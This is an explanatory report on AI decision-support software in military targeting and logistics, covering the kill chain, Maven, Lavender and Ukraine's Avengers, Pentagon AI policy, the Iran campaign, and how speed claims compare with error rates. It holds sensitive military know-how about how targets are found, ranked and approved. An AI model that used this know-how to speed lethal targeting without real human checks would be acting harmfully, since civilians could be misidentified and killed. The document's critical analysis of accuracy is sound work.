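# Military AI Decision Support in Targeting and Logistics: Speed, Accuracy and the Cost of Error Near Nuclear Weapons

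## What a military decision-support system does

A military decision-support system is software that finds or sorts information, or recommends actions, and leaves the decision to a person. The idea dates from the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand as long decision trees. Newer systems learn patterns from large collections of data, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"*. Armed forces use such software, or plan to, to manage supply, maintenance and flight schedules and to help choose what to attack. Its workings are easiest to see in targeting, where published doctrine sets out the steps and a mistake can kill people within the hour.

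### One site, six steps

In an invented example, a long metal shed stands beside a railway siding outside a market town, in a country at war with its neighbour. The neighbour's air force keeps a target record for the shed, with its coordinates, a description ("army vehicle depot") and the date of the last check, two years ago. One morning a satellite image shows six long trailers in the yard that were not there last week. They could be rocket launchers. Nobody in the air force knows that a farm co-operative bought the shed last spring and that the trailers are loaded with irrigation pipe.

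The next stage is the targeting cycle, which soldiers often call the kill chain. For targets that appear at short notice, American air planners divide it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes what people do at each step. Planned strikes involve essentially the same work, but planners have three or four days to do it, while a fleeting target may allow only minutes. The US Army's brigades and divisions divide similar work into decide, detect, deliver and assess, according to the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*.

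Analysts used to search images for the trailers by eye, and there were too few analysts. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command until 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his people often left a lot of information "on the floor". Software can now go through every image, mark each long trailer and compare the yard with last week's. But the U.S. Air Force tells commanders to point sensors at things they have reason to expect, and not to ask for unfocused detection. A program that scans a whole province for anything unusual is doing unfocused detection on a large scale, and it will flag many harmless places, such as farmyards. Anything it flags may become a nomination, which is a proposal to treat that place as a target.

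Fixing the site means establishing what and exactly where it is. Staff once did this by turning other sensors on the yard, perhaps diverting a drone, and searching the files for more about the place. Software can now put the satellite image, the drone video, intercepted calls and the old target record on one screen, with a score beside them. In the invented case, the record and the image don't confirm each other, though they seem to, because the record is about who owned the shed two years ago and the image is about the shape of some trailers.

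If a trailer drives off, somebody has to track it. Operators did this by watching video, and if they lost the vehicle they had to fix its position again, or even find it again. Software can follow a vehicle through hours of footage, which spares people tedious work. It can also pick up the wrong trailer after the right one passes under a bridge, and the track on the screen will still look unbroken.

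The "target" step can take the longest because it includes most of the checks. Staff check the shed against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to civilians nearby, choose a weapon and ask for approval. Software may rank the shed against other nominations, suggest a weapon and draft the paperwork. It can also search the no-strike list instantly, but the search would not find the co-operative, which is not on the list.

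At the engage step, a person confirms that the target is hostile and orders the attack, and the weapon's operator has to receive and understand the order. Decision-support software does the least at this step, mainly passing on the order and the coordinates. Analysts then assess whether the strike had the intended effect and whether to attack again. Software can help them compare images from before and after the strike, but an image of a collapsed roof doesn't show whether the shed held rockets or pipe.

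According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*, the manual kill chain takes 15 to 20 minutes or more from an observer spotting a target to the first shot. The document describes AI's main contribution as shortening each step without replacing any of them. In the case of the shed, this means reaching the wrong answer sooner, but if the trailers had been launchers about to fire on a city, the faster process could have saved many lives.

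### Three kinds of AI

That story involves quite different techniques, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. This is Wood and colleagues' central complaint about debates that treat "military AI" as a single thing.

An image-recognition program learns from pictures that people have labelled. Given enough images marked "tank" or "lorry", it adjusts its internal settings until it can label new images, typically with a confidence score. Staff choose a cut-off, and the program flags anything that scores above it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine offers developers 5 million annotated frames from military missions for this kind of training. These programs are less reliable on images that differ from those they were trained on. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, points to trouble with unusual lighting and surroundings.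 A program could also struggle with a kind of trailer that rarely appears in its training pictures.

Data fusion combines records from many sources, and ranking puts them in order. Palantir, the company behind the Pentagon's main targeting platform, sells a data-fusion product called MetaConstellation that draws on satellites, radar, acoustic sensors, ship-tracking signals and social media, and alerts the user when a preset condition is met. Lavender, an Israeli ranking system, combines patterns of phone calls and messages, social-media links and changes of address into a score estimating how likely each person is to be a threat, and flags the highest scorers for possible attack. The score depends on which traits the designers chose to count, and where to set the threshold for flagging someone is a command decision.

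Language models learn to continue a passage of text plausibly, which makes them good at summarising forty reports in a page, translating an intercepted message or drafting an order. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), a former US Navy intelligence officer explains that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, picked out possible targets from satellite and other data, while Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helped planners sort the information and set priorities. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) observe in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors at present are often plausible falsehoods, which are harder to catch than obvious breakdowns.

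One screen may combine all of this. The system uses the label "launcher" on the trailers to score the shed, then turns that score into a confident sentence in the morning summary. A reader can't tell that the sentence rests on one image unless the system has kept its provenance, the record of which source each statement came from.

### Where decision support shades into an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds the border between the two definitions unclear in places, for example when a formation of tanks scatters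 after a commander has approved an attack on it.

The software in the shed story is not a weapon, so it falls on neither side of that border. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn set out the sequence in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. Leaders decide to begin an operation, and staffs then work out what to attack, sometimes with decision-support software. Forces use a weapon only after that, and the weapon may have a lot of autonomy or none.

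As a result, rules about weapons do not automatically apply to the software that proposes their targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive, last updated in 2023, does not cover the use and testing of the newer AI. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may be used in the kill chain. Horowitz (2025) showed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that, even for weapons, US policy does not contain the "human in the loop" requirement that officials cite.

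The public has assurances instead. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and added that AI can turn work that took hours or even days into seconds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens a study of these systems with both remarks. The two are in tension. Suppose the officer who must approve the shed as a target has three minutes, as the analyst does in the Airwars story. She has time to read the summary and look at the score, but not to order another drone pass or find out whether the army still owns the place. She makes the final decision, but all the information she bases it on comes from the software.

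IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that these systems shape the available choices before a human is involved. Critics raised a related worry at a Washington hearing in September 2026, which Oliverio (2026) covered in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. At the extreme, the person adds only a short delay and a formal approval, and the arrangement differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon.

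A fast approval can still be careful, since an officer who has studied a site for a week may need only a minute. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* allows that, in a perfect world, handing technical detail to software would leave people more time for questions such as whether a strike is lawful. Kahn and colleagues also dispute the best-known example of hasty approval. They think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and they attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If they are right, more of the responsibility lies with whoever set the rules, though the individual checks would be no more thorough. When an official promises that a human decides, it seems fair to ask how long that person had and how often anyone refused approval.

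### The words for being wrong

If the software flags the pipe trailers as launchers, it has produced a false positive, meaning it has wrongly identified something as a target or threat. This error could endanger the farmers. The software could also miss a real launcher under a barn roof in the next village. Missing a real target or threat is called a false negative, and this one could endanger troops within the launcher's range.

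Precision is the share of objects flagged as launchers that really are launchers. Recall is the share of all launchers present that the software finds. Staff can often trade one for the other, since lowering the cut-off for flagging an object catches more launchers but also mistakes more pipes for launchers. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says its Avengers platform identifies 70% of enemy military equipment in real time. That appears to be a recall figure. Without a precision figure as well, readers cannot tell what share of the objects it flags are something else, such as tractors.

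Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the object sought is among everything examined. Most long trailers in a known artillery park are military, but hardly any are in a farming province in spring. The same program with the same settings will have much worse precision in the farming province because it has many more chances to mistake pipe for rockets.

These terms don't distinguish between the reasons an output was wrong, and the remedy depends on the reason. The model may have made a mistake, as it did with the trailers, and another sensor might catch that. Or the data may be old. Even if image recognition correctly labeled the trailers as farm equipment, the system could still rank the shed near the top because the record describes an army depot. A better model wouldn't fix this error, because the sale is missing from the data.

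The user may also ask the wrong question. Suppose a staff officer wants to find rocket units but asks for sites with a sharp rise in heavy traffic. The software correctly lists the shed, but this doesn't tell the officer whether rocket units are there. Finally, the user may misunderstand a correct output, for instance by taking a score of 90 to mean a 90% chance that the site is military, when it means only that the shed ranks above 90% of the other sites on the list. Users may also disbelieve a correct output. The American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the output.

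CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* urges armed forces to consider scope, data quality and the interaction between people and machines, which largely overlap with the failures described above. A more accurate model, which a supplier may offer as the solution, addresses the first of these failures but may leave the others unresolved.

### When the other side has nuclear weapons

Now suppose that the country with the shed has nuclear weapons, and that some of its launchers can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. The attacker's software is then nuclear-adjacent, meaning that it can affect a nuclear-armed state or its forces but is not part of nuclear command and control. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. The country's government might see a mistaken strike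 on the shed as the start of an attempt to disarm it. Supply software can be nuclear-adjacent too. If a program moves fuel and munitions to a border base because the roads there are better, the country across the border may think an attack is being prepared. A conflict that grows because one side misreads the intent behind the other's actions is called inadvertent escalation.

### What outsiders can know

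Much of the evidence about these systems comes from journalism, officials' remarks and leaks, because the systems are classified. Wood and colleagues admit that some of their descriptions involve educated guesses, and CSET complains that public discussion has relied on "mostly vague notions" of how armed forces might use the software.

Published doctrine sets out what staff should do, which may differ from what they actually do when they are busy. Even doctrine can reach the public second-hand. In April 2026, for example, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. The account in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays what the news agency Bloomberg found in internal documents.

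Officials' statements are most useful for quantities. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that US forces had used AI to help deliver over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours. Task & Purpose confirmed that the document is authentic, and a sworn statement carries more weight than a social media post. But the figure measures throughput, the number of items a system or team processes in a given time. It does not measure how many of those targets the planners had identified correctly.

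Company marketing deserves more suspicion, and Wood and colleagues find that journalists often repeat Palantir's without much scrutiny. Leaks and anonymous interviews come closest to describing daily practice, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check. Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. In defending its use of these systems, Israel has played them down as something like a glorified spreadsheet. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, but both could also be right, because a spreadsheet that ranks people for attack is a decision-support system.

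## Which systems are in use and how widely

The public knows more about Maven than about any other decision-support system. Maven is the whole Pentagon programme, including the image-recognition models that pick out objects in drone and satellite pictures. Staff see the results and act on them on a platform called the Maven Smart System. Officials often use "Maven" to mean either the programme or the platform.

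### Maven from 2017 to 2026

In 2017, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat, according to *Written Statement for the Record*, testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's AI chief (Stanley, 2026). Project Maven was meant to have software review the video first and alert analysts to anything of interest. Google supplied early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over as the main industry partner soon afterwards, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

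Analysts needed more than image recognition. According to Stanley, even the best models were of little use to people who had to switch between eight unconnected screens and then paste the results into PowerPoint. Engineers therefore worked alongside military units to build a shared display that suited the analysts' work. They did much of this during exercises at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* treats that work as a case of users driving the design. By 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

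Stanley demonstrated the platform in March 2026. With a few clicks, a user marks an object as a "detection" and sends it into a workflow. The system proposes courses of action and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack, comparing their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effects on the same platform. Maven began with the "find" step of the targeting cycle and now supports all six steps.

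That change matters to anyone relying on an older assessment. A former senior defence official told the trade publication DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing information and one for commanding forces are "two fundamentally different things" (*Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, 2026). Staff using an information-sharing platform take possible targets from the software and review them elsewhere, whereas they could run the attack itself from a command platform.

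Use of Palantir's Maven Smart System has grown quickly. The company's first contract for the platform, in May 2024, was worth $480 million and initially covered five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, and by March 2026 every combatant command had Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. From 1 October, the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised staff at every level of the commands its order covers, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026).

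CSIS estimated roughly 80,000 users in spring 2026 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months, but Stanley told Congress in May that there were "over 50 thousand". He also described hundreds of people working on shared material at the same time, which is a measure of concurrent use rather than total users. Either total could include both targeting officers and people who check fuel stocks once a month.

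On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. His memo also moved management of the platform from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had produced the image-recognition models, to the Pentagon's AI office. Feinberg argued that the new status would bring rigorous testing and clear accountability, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

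Emelia Probasco, who studies Maven at CSET, thinks it spread so fast because it had "very little structure". She also thinks the armed services had not organised proper training because Maven lacked formal status. The Army was still catching up on training that winter. In *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army), a training official explains that units were receiving Maven so fast that instruction had to follow as quickly as possible. The Army held a week of lessons for future instructors from 23 to 27 February, ending the day before the war with Iran began.

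It isn't clear how uniform the result is. In August an official would say only that the department was still evaluating "programmatic options" for command software. Sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed little about progress beyond "fragmented deployments". A month later Stanley described a platform that had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). It was also taking in data on supply, readiness and budgets (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Both accounts could be right, since a platform can be in use in every command and still work differently in each. Merging the older tools saves staff much copying, but it may also remove a check, because two separate databases could hold conflicting information about a site and prompt someone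 to ask why.

### What the January strategy orders

Maven's expansion is part of a wider policy. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, set out its AI Acceleration Strategy in a memo of 9 January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every part of the department to become "AI-first" and launched seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for uses ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, gives commercial language models to the department's three million staff. Each military department, combatant command and defence agency also had 30 days to name at least three AI projects of its own.

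Several less prominent orders have more bearing on reliability. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing a supplier. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed. Hegseth counts testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding and writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

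This is hard to reconcile with Feinberg's promise of rigorous testing two months later. A 30-day deadline leaves a testing office little time to find out how a new model fails. The strategy does require the AI office to track how fast projects deploy, how quickly they complete a cycle of work, how much people use the systems and how the systems affect the mission. The office must also set benchmarks for "objectivity". None of these measures is an error rate, although the office could include one under mission effects.

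### Who has which tools

GenAI.mil has the most users. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini and added versions of Grok and ChatGPT at the end of August 2026. By then it had 1.7 million users, according to Fortune (2026). It is for unclassified work, including sensitive unclassified documents. Hegseth has instructed that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

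Far fewer people have access to Maven, which also runs on classified networks and requires both an account and permission to use the network. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announces deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, to bring more models to those networks.

Headquarters chooses these platforms, but staff at lower levels decide much of how they are used. In April, DefenseScoop (2026) reported a senior official's statement that defence staff had recently used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents. Three weeks later, Stanley testified that over 60,000 agents had been deployed. The figures may differ because not every agent built is put to use. Maven also has a tool that lets users build functions on a language model without writing code. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent,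 2026) describes technologists doing similar rapid development during the Iran war inside Transportation Command, the headquarters that moves troops and cargo. The Air Force is retiring its own chatbot in favour of GenAI.mil, whereas the Army is keeping some of its earlier models, according to DefenseScoop.

Letting people build the tools for their own jobs has real advantages, and Maven itself grew that way, but it makes approval harder. A staff officer could spend an afternoon writing an agent that reads reports on rural buildings and returns the ten most suspicious. That agent is a decision-support system, but she may not think of it as one, and the testers may never hear of it. Congress also has trouble finding out what is in use. In July, Senator Warren's office objected in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) to how little the department was communicating about its use of these tools.

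### The language models inside Maven

Language models were a late addition to Maven. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks through its own software. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on those networks. Users can ask Claude about uploaded documents or build assistants that draw on military data. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the geospatial agency, described a more ambitious use, in which a language model takes in thousands of detections from the image-recognition models, looks for patterns over time and helps an analyst work out what an enemy intends.

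Commanders can ask the system to list a certain kind of site, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the sites by importance. After an attack, it can review damage reports and produce a new list, as Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Two people familiar with the system told the Washington Post that most parts of the military were using Claude, paired with Maven, every day. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints part of that report.

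A contract dispute then showed how much the Pentagon depended on a single supplier. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", but the January strategy requires contracts to allow "any lawful use". On 26 February, two days before the war, Anthropic refused to accept such a term. In early March, Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk, and the department's information chief ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court ruled in the Pentagon's favour, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

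The armed forces nevertheless kept using Claude during the war because they had no replacement ready. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on another model. By mid-June, Stanley had stated under oath that Grok was in use within Maven, according to *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, a report by the news agency AFP published by Space War.

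Maven's underlying language model changed within a few months, but the system kept its name. Test results for Maven with Claude are little guide to how Maven performs with Grok, since two language models can summarise the same reports differently and make different mistakes. Because new models arrive every few weeks, an evaluation needs to give the model version as well as the platform name. The "any lawful use" rule also removes limits that a supplier might set, leaving those set by law and the Pentagon's own policy.

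### The scale of use in Iran

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Klare lists over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in the industrial base, which together make up less than 40% of the total. The White House maintained that every target was military, but reporters found that the strikes had also destroyed civilian buildings.

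According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion piece that cites Reuters, Maven supported almost all of these strikes. The piece puts the total slightly higher, at 13,500. Stanley says that Maven "enabled" the campaign or "helped" with it.

Words such as "supported" cover very different kinds of help. Suppose the air force watching the pipe trailers has a platform like Maven. Its image-recognition model might have found the trailers. Or a planner might have taken the shed from an old file and used the platform only to see it on a map. The software might only have recommended an aircraft, or shown the yard after the attack. An official could truthfully describe the strike as "supported" in every case, but AI found the target only in the first.

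The phrase therefore doesn't mean that AI chose 13,000 targets. Some coverage has claimed more than the evidence supports. Army Technology wrote that American forces used Maven "to execute the bombing" of an Iranian school, but Klare says it is unclear whether AI played any role in that strike. A former senior defence official complained to DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

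It would be equally hasty to conclude that people chose the targets and the software only kept the lists. A person may have nominated a site months ago, but the software may have moved it from, say, 4,000th place to 40th, and only the sites near the top get bombed that day. It would help to know how many of the 13,000 targets began as machine detections, how many came from existing records, and how many proposed targets reviewers rejected. Admiral Cooper did not identify the AI systems his command was using when he gave his assurance about human decisions, DefenseScoop noted.

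### Other armed forces

There is much less evidence on other countries. For Israel, the interviews about Lavender remain the main source, though Human Rights Watch also warned in 2024 that the country's digital tools in Gaza relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates. Ukraine's defence ministry publishes material on its Avengers platform. It knows its own systems at first hand, but it also has a motive to impress allies and suppliers. Ukrainian drones that can chase a target by themselves after locking on to it are weapons with some autonomy, not decision support.

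Britain's Project Asgard uses AI to speed up battlefield analysis for a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers. Army Technology repeats the British Army's figure for the time saved but doesn't say how anyone checked the quality of the analysis. NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations. The date comes from *Project Maven* on updategamers.netlify.app, a weak source because it is an unofficial copy of a Wikipedia article. CSIS confirms that NATO allies use the platform.

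American officials often cite China and Russia as a reason to hurry, but they say little about what either country has in service. Stanley told Congress that the Chinese state had invested an estimated $150–300 billion in the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI over recent decades. That spending doesn't show that a Chinese headquarters uses AI to rank targets. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, but he named no particular system. His example was a weapon that fires when it detects movement, which would be an autonomous weapon rather than decision support.

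| User | Function | Who uses it, and when | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Maven Smart System | Combines data, flags and ranks targets, recommends weapons | All combatant commands; over 100,000 users in September 2026 | Good on scale, from testimony and budget papers; weak on accuracy |
| Israel: Lavender | Scores people as possible targets | Military intelligence; Gaza war | Detailed, but mostly from anonymous interviews |
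| Ukraine: Avengers | Recognises enemy equipment | Armed forces; war with Russia | First-hand, from the ministry that promotes it |
| Britain: Project Asgard | Speeds up battlefield analysis | British Army; reported in 2026 | The army's own claim, in the trade press |
| NATO: Maven Smart System NATO | Alliance version of Maven | Allied Command Operations; bought in March 2025 | Fair on the purchase, poor on actual use |
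| China | Not established | Not established | An American estimate of infrastructure spending |
| Russia | Not established | Not established | A retired American general's assertion |

The table compares what is publicly known, which may be quite different from what each country has. The United States looks furthest ahead partly because its officials must testify to Congress and publish budgets. The gaps for China and Russia are not evidence that their forces lack such systems.

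### The case for expansion

Supporters point first to the amount of data. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images, and the American military collects far more than Maxar does. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody ever looked at the footage, so anything it showed was missed. Even a mediocre program will find some launchers that people would have missed, and may also find signs that a building is full of civilians.

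There is also a shortage of people. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. His figures are rough, but the complaint is credible because many older systems couldn't exchange data. Tired people also make mistakes. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI is often faster and more accurate than an analyst working alone. He gave no figures for accuracy, but the claim is plausible for dull tasks such as counting lorries late in a long shift.

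The third argument is that delay helps the opponent. A mobile launcher may leave before a slow staff has agreed to attack it, and in Iran, according to Klare, American officials valued being able to hit forces again before they could recover. Hegseth's strategy goes further and treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins".

The first two arguments are strong, but they mostly justify software that searches images and brings records together. They give weaker support to software that ranks targets or drafts the reasons for attacking them, because a shortage of analysts also means a shortage of people to check the output. The argument from speed is strong when the target is a launcher about to fire. It is very weak when the target is a building that will still be there next week, because staff would have time to send another drone or telephone someone who knows the town.

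## How to read a claim about speed, and how to test accuracy

When officials cite a number to show how well these systems work, it nearly always measures speed. Three figures come up repeatedly: 20 people doing the work of 2,000, 80 targets an hour instead of 30, and 1,000 decisions an hour. All three began as more modest claims than the versions now in circulation, and none came with a count of correct decisions.

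### Where the speed claims come from

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 comes from CSET's study of Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. According to the study, the corps' targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. The study doesn't define "performance", though it says the general in charge judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. Scarlet Dragon begins with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The organisers of an exercise normally know which targets are real, so they could have counted the cell's mistakes, but the study doesn't report a count.

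The two head counts may not cover the same kinds of people either. The 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported the Iraq cell, whereas the 20 are only the cell itself. Those 20 also relied on company engineers who worked alongside them and on software from at least 21 firms. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) says that AI reduced a team of 2,000 to 20, which sounds as if a single unit had shrunk by that much. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) still opens with the comparison, two years after the original study.

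The figure of 80 targets an hour is one officer's estimate. *Killing More with Less Using AI*, an essay by Eltaher on a personal website, traces it to a February 2024 Bloomberg article. A senior targeting officer in the same corps estimated that an analyst could process about 80 potential targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. The officer may well be right about the pace, but processing 80 targets in an hour doesn't show how many were identified correctly.

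The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour was a goal. CSET wrote that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, and rejecting a possible target counted as a decision. Whitworth (2025), then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, still called it a "vision" in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. Breaking Defense (2025) and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* also reported it as a goal.

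Other writers have reported the hope as an achievement or as a different goal. Eltaher writes that Whitworth confirmed Maven was already generating 1,000 recommendations an hour. The Noema magazine essay *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes a goal of hitting 1,000 targets an hour. Vision of Humanity, a website run by a peace research institute, reports that Admiral Cooper "seemingly confirmed" that the armed forces had reached the benchmark. Cooper had said only that some processes now took seconds, and gave no hourly figure.

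In the war with Iran, the whole American force struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 14 an hour, according to the White House total that Klare reports. On the first day it struck 1,000, or about 42 an hour. A staff making 1,000 decisions an hour would get through the entire war's list in 13 hours. The number of strikes doesn't show whether the Army has met its aim, though, since planners may reject many sites for each one they attack.

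A newer claim, of 5,000 targets a day, has changed between sources in the same way. An anonymous official told Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg journalist who wrote a history of Project Maven, that language models had made targeting five times faster. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the system could "process" about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, describes the ability to identify and hit 5,000 a day. Hitting 5,000 would be five times the number American forces struck on the first day in Iran.

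Whitworth's speech shows how easily speed can be reported in place of accuracy. He said that nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, and then that the best way to judge the year was to measure how quickly the models reached a conclusion. Their delay had improved by 80%, but he gave no figure for how often they were right. In one exercise, a targeting cell's time from detection to attack had also fallen from hours to minutes.

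The Pentagon also measured the volume of AI use during the Iran war. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, use of Maven reached about 20 billion tokens a day, a token being a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. That figure is a good measure of how much computing power the department needs, but it would also rise if staff repeated questions because they distrusted the first answers.

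### Errors per hour

Suppose one nomination in ten is wrong. A staff that makes 30 nominations an hour then makes 3 errors an hour, and at 80 nominations it makes 8. To stay at 3 errors at the faster pace, it would have to cut its error rate to 3.75%. At 1,000 nominations an hour, it would make 100 errors, and it would need an error rate of 0.3% to stay at 3.

Later checks will catch some of these wrong nominations before they become strikes. But whoever does the checking now has to find eight mistakes in the time they used to have for three.

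The faster staff also makes 72 correct nominations an hour instead of 27, and the proportion of errors is the same. On a fixed list of 240 sites, it will make 24 mistakes at either pace but finish in three hours instead of eight. So the harm depends on what commanders do with the five hours they have saved. If they ask for another 400 sites, they should expect another 40 mistakes, and probably more, because staffs tend to nominate the surest sites first. CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System, which suggests that commanders used at least some of the extra speed to attack more places.

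An error rate as low as 0.3% is also hard to demonstrate. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 nominations and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate were 0.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of this result, so about 1,000 flawless cases are the minimum needed to support the claim. With only 200 flawless cases, the true rate could, by the same standard, be as high as 1.5%. At 1,000 nominations an hour, that would mean 15 errors an hour instead of 3.

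### Rare targets and false flags

How many nominations are wrong depends heavily on where the software searches. Suppose a program examines 100,000 objects in a farming province, and 500 of them are real targets. If it has 90% recall, it finds 450 of the targets and misses 50. A false-positive rate of 1% means that it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,500 harmless objects, or 995 of them.

Staff therefore receive 1,445 flags, of which 450 are correct. Precision is 31%, so more than two flags in three point at something harmless, even though 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate both sound like good results.

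A supplier could truthfully describe the same program as 99% accurate, because it sorts 98,955 of the 100,000 objects correctly. But a program that never flagged anything would be 99.5% accurate. When targets are rare, overall accuracy is almost useless, so anyone given a single accuracy figure should ask for precision and recall instead.

Finding every real target would raise precision only to 33%. To reach 90%, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.05%. It may be easier to add a second sensor. If a radar confirmed 90% of the real targets and only 10% of the false ones, staff would have 405 correct flags and about 100 wrong ones, a precision of 80%, but they would miss another 45 targets. This calculation assumes that the two sensors make different mistakes, whereas a radar that responds to long metal tubes would confirm the irrigation pipe too.

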